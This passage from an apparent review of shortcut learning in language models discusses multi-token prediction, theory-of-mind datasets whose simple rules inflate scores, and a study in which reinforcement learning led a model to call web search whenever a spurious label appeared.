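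A further experiment tested whether multi-token prediction helps only by making the lookup less useful. It used binary trees, where every node on the path has two outgoing edges, so the previous node does not determine the next one. Next-token models now improved with more data and larger networks, but multi-token models still did better in most settings. When the task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, accuracy rose from 10.4 per cent with next-token prediction to 87.5 per cent with seven-token prediction. On an arithmetic puzzle, it rose only from 60.3 to 64.9 per cent. The formula task has no known lookup to block, so these gains cannot measure reliance on a shortcut.

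*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a different training target, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next internal vector from its current one and the next token. This encourages the transformer, without changing its architecture, to summarise at each position everything it needs for later predictions, as a recurrent network must. Teoh and colleagues report better planning than with next-token prediction, but this is again a gain in accuracy, which does not show how much a model relies on a given cue.

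### Reinforcement learning and written reasoning

The data used to compare training methods can also make a method look better or worse than it is. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found this in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* for theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe or want. A typical question is where Anna thinks an apple is after someone has moved it in her absence. The answer follows from tracking who saw what, though questions about attitudes and intentions are less exact.

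Zhong and colleagues first looked for shortcuts in eight datasets. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules, turned each rule into a program and measured its accuracy. These tests and a check for telltale words identified shortcuts in four of the datasets. In the synthetic dataset ExploreToM, two rules that ignored the characters' beliefs gave the correct answer to 87 per cent of the questions. One named the only or most prominent room in the story, and the other named the last container mentioned.

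They then compared three ways of training a language model with 7 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning taught it the correct answers without any reasoning. The other two methods used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, and one of them also had the model write out its reasoning before answering. The last column shows results for models trained and tested on OpenToM, a dataset in which the researchers found no shortcuts.

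| Training method | Trained and tested on ExploreToM | Trained on ExploreToM, tested on Hi-ToM | Trained and tested on OpenToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 43.6% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95.8% | 34.2% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 96.1% | 34.0% | 78.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% | 89.1% |

The three methods ranked in the opposite order on ExploreToM and OpenToM. The differences on ExploreToM were small, and supervised fine-tuning came first there with a 3-billion-parameter model. At both model sizes, however, reinforcement learning with reasoning came last on ExploreToM and first on OpenToM. All three methods also lowered the model's score on Hi-ToM, so the high scores on ExploreToM did not reflect a general skill.

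Zhong and colleagues plausibly attribute the reversal to shortcuts, but the two datasets also differ in their stories and questions. A version of ExploreToM in which the simple rules no longer worked would be a better comparison. Hi-ToM is also an imperfect test, because the researchers found that a different simple rule solves about 95 per cent of it.

A more direct test edited a few words in each OpenToM story to change the correct answer, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". These edits lowered accuracy by 17.1 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 7.9 points after reinforcement learning with reasoning. When the model answered immediately, reinforcement learning did worse than supervised fine-tuning, so the written reasoning seems to matter more than reinforcement learning itself. The study did not include supervised training on written reasoning, which had worked well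 for György and colleagues on logic puzzles.

### Rewarding intermediate decisions

Reinforcement learning can also create a shortcut that barely shows in the final answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that could search the web or run Python code. Its 1,000 training questions were half factual and half mathematical. In one experiment, every factual question began with a label resembling a web reference, and no mathematical question did. The reward depended only on the final answer.

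The researchers then presented the same new school-level mathematics problems with and without the label. The model searched the web on 0.9 per cent of problems without the label and 40.1 per cent with it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 84.4 and 83.0 per cent, because the model could ignore a useless search result and still solve the problem. The difference in search rate therefore measured reliance on the label far better than accuracy did.

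Attaching Python-related labels to the mathematical training questions had little comparable effect. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model links a cue to a tool only after learning to use the tool well, since accuracy rose during training on the factual questions but not on the mathematical ones. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because there were two tools and only one was learned well. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-like labels on factual questions increased searches by at most 3.5 points.

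Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every tool call that another language model judged unnecessary, in order to remove the shortcut. The search rate on the mathematics problems fell to 0.2 per cent with or without the label, and accuracy did not fall. This method does not require a list of cues, but the judge must be able to tell when a question requires a tool, which is the decision the model was supposed to learn.
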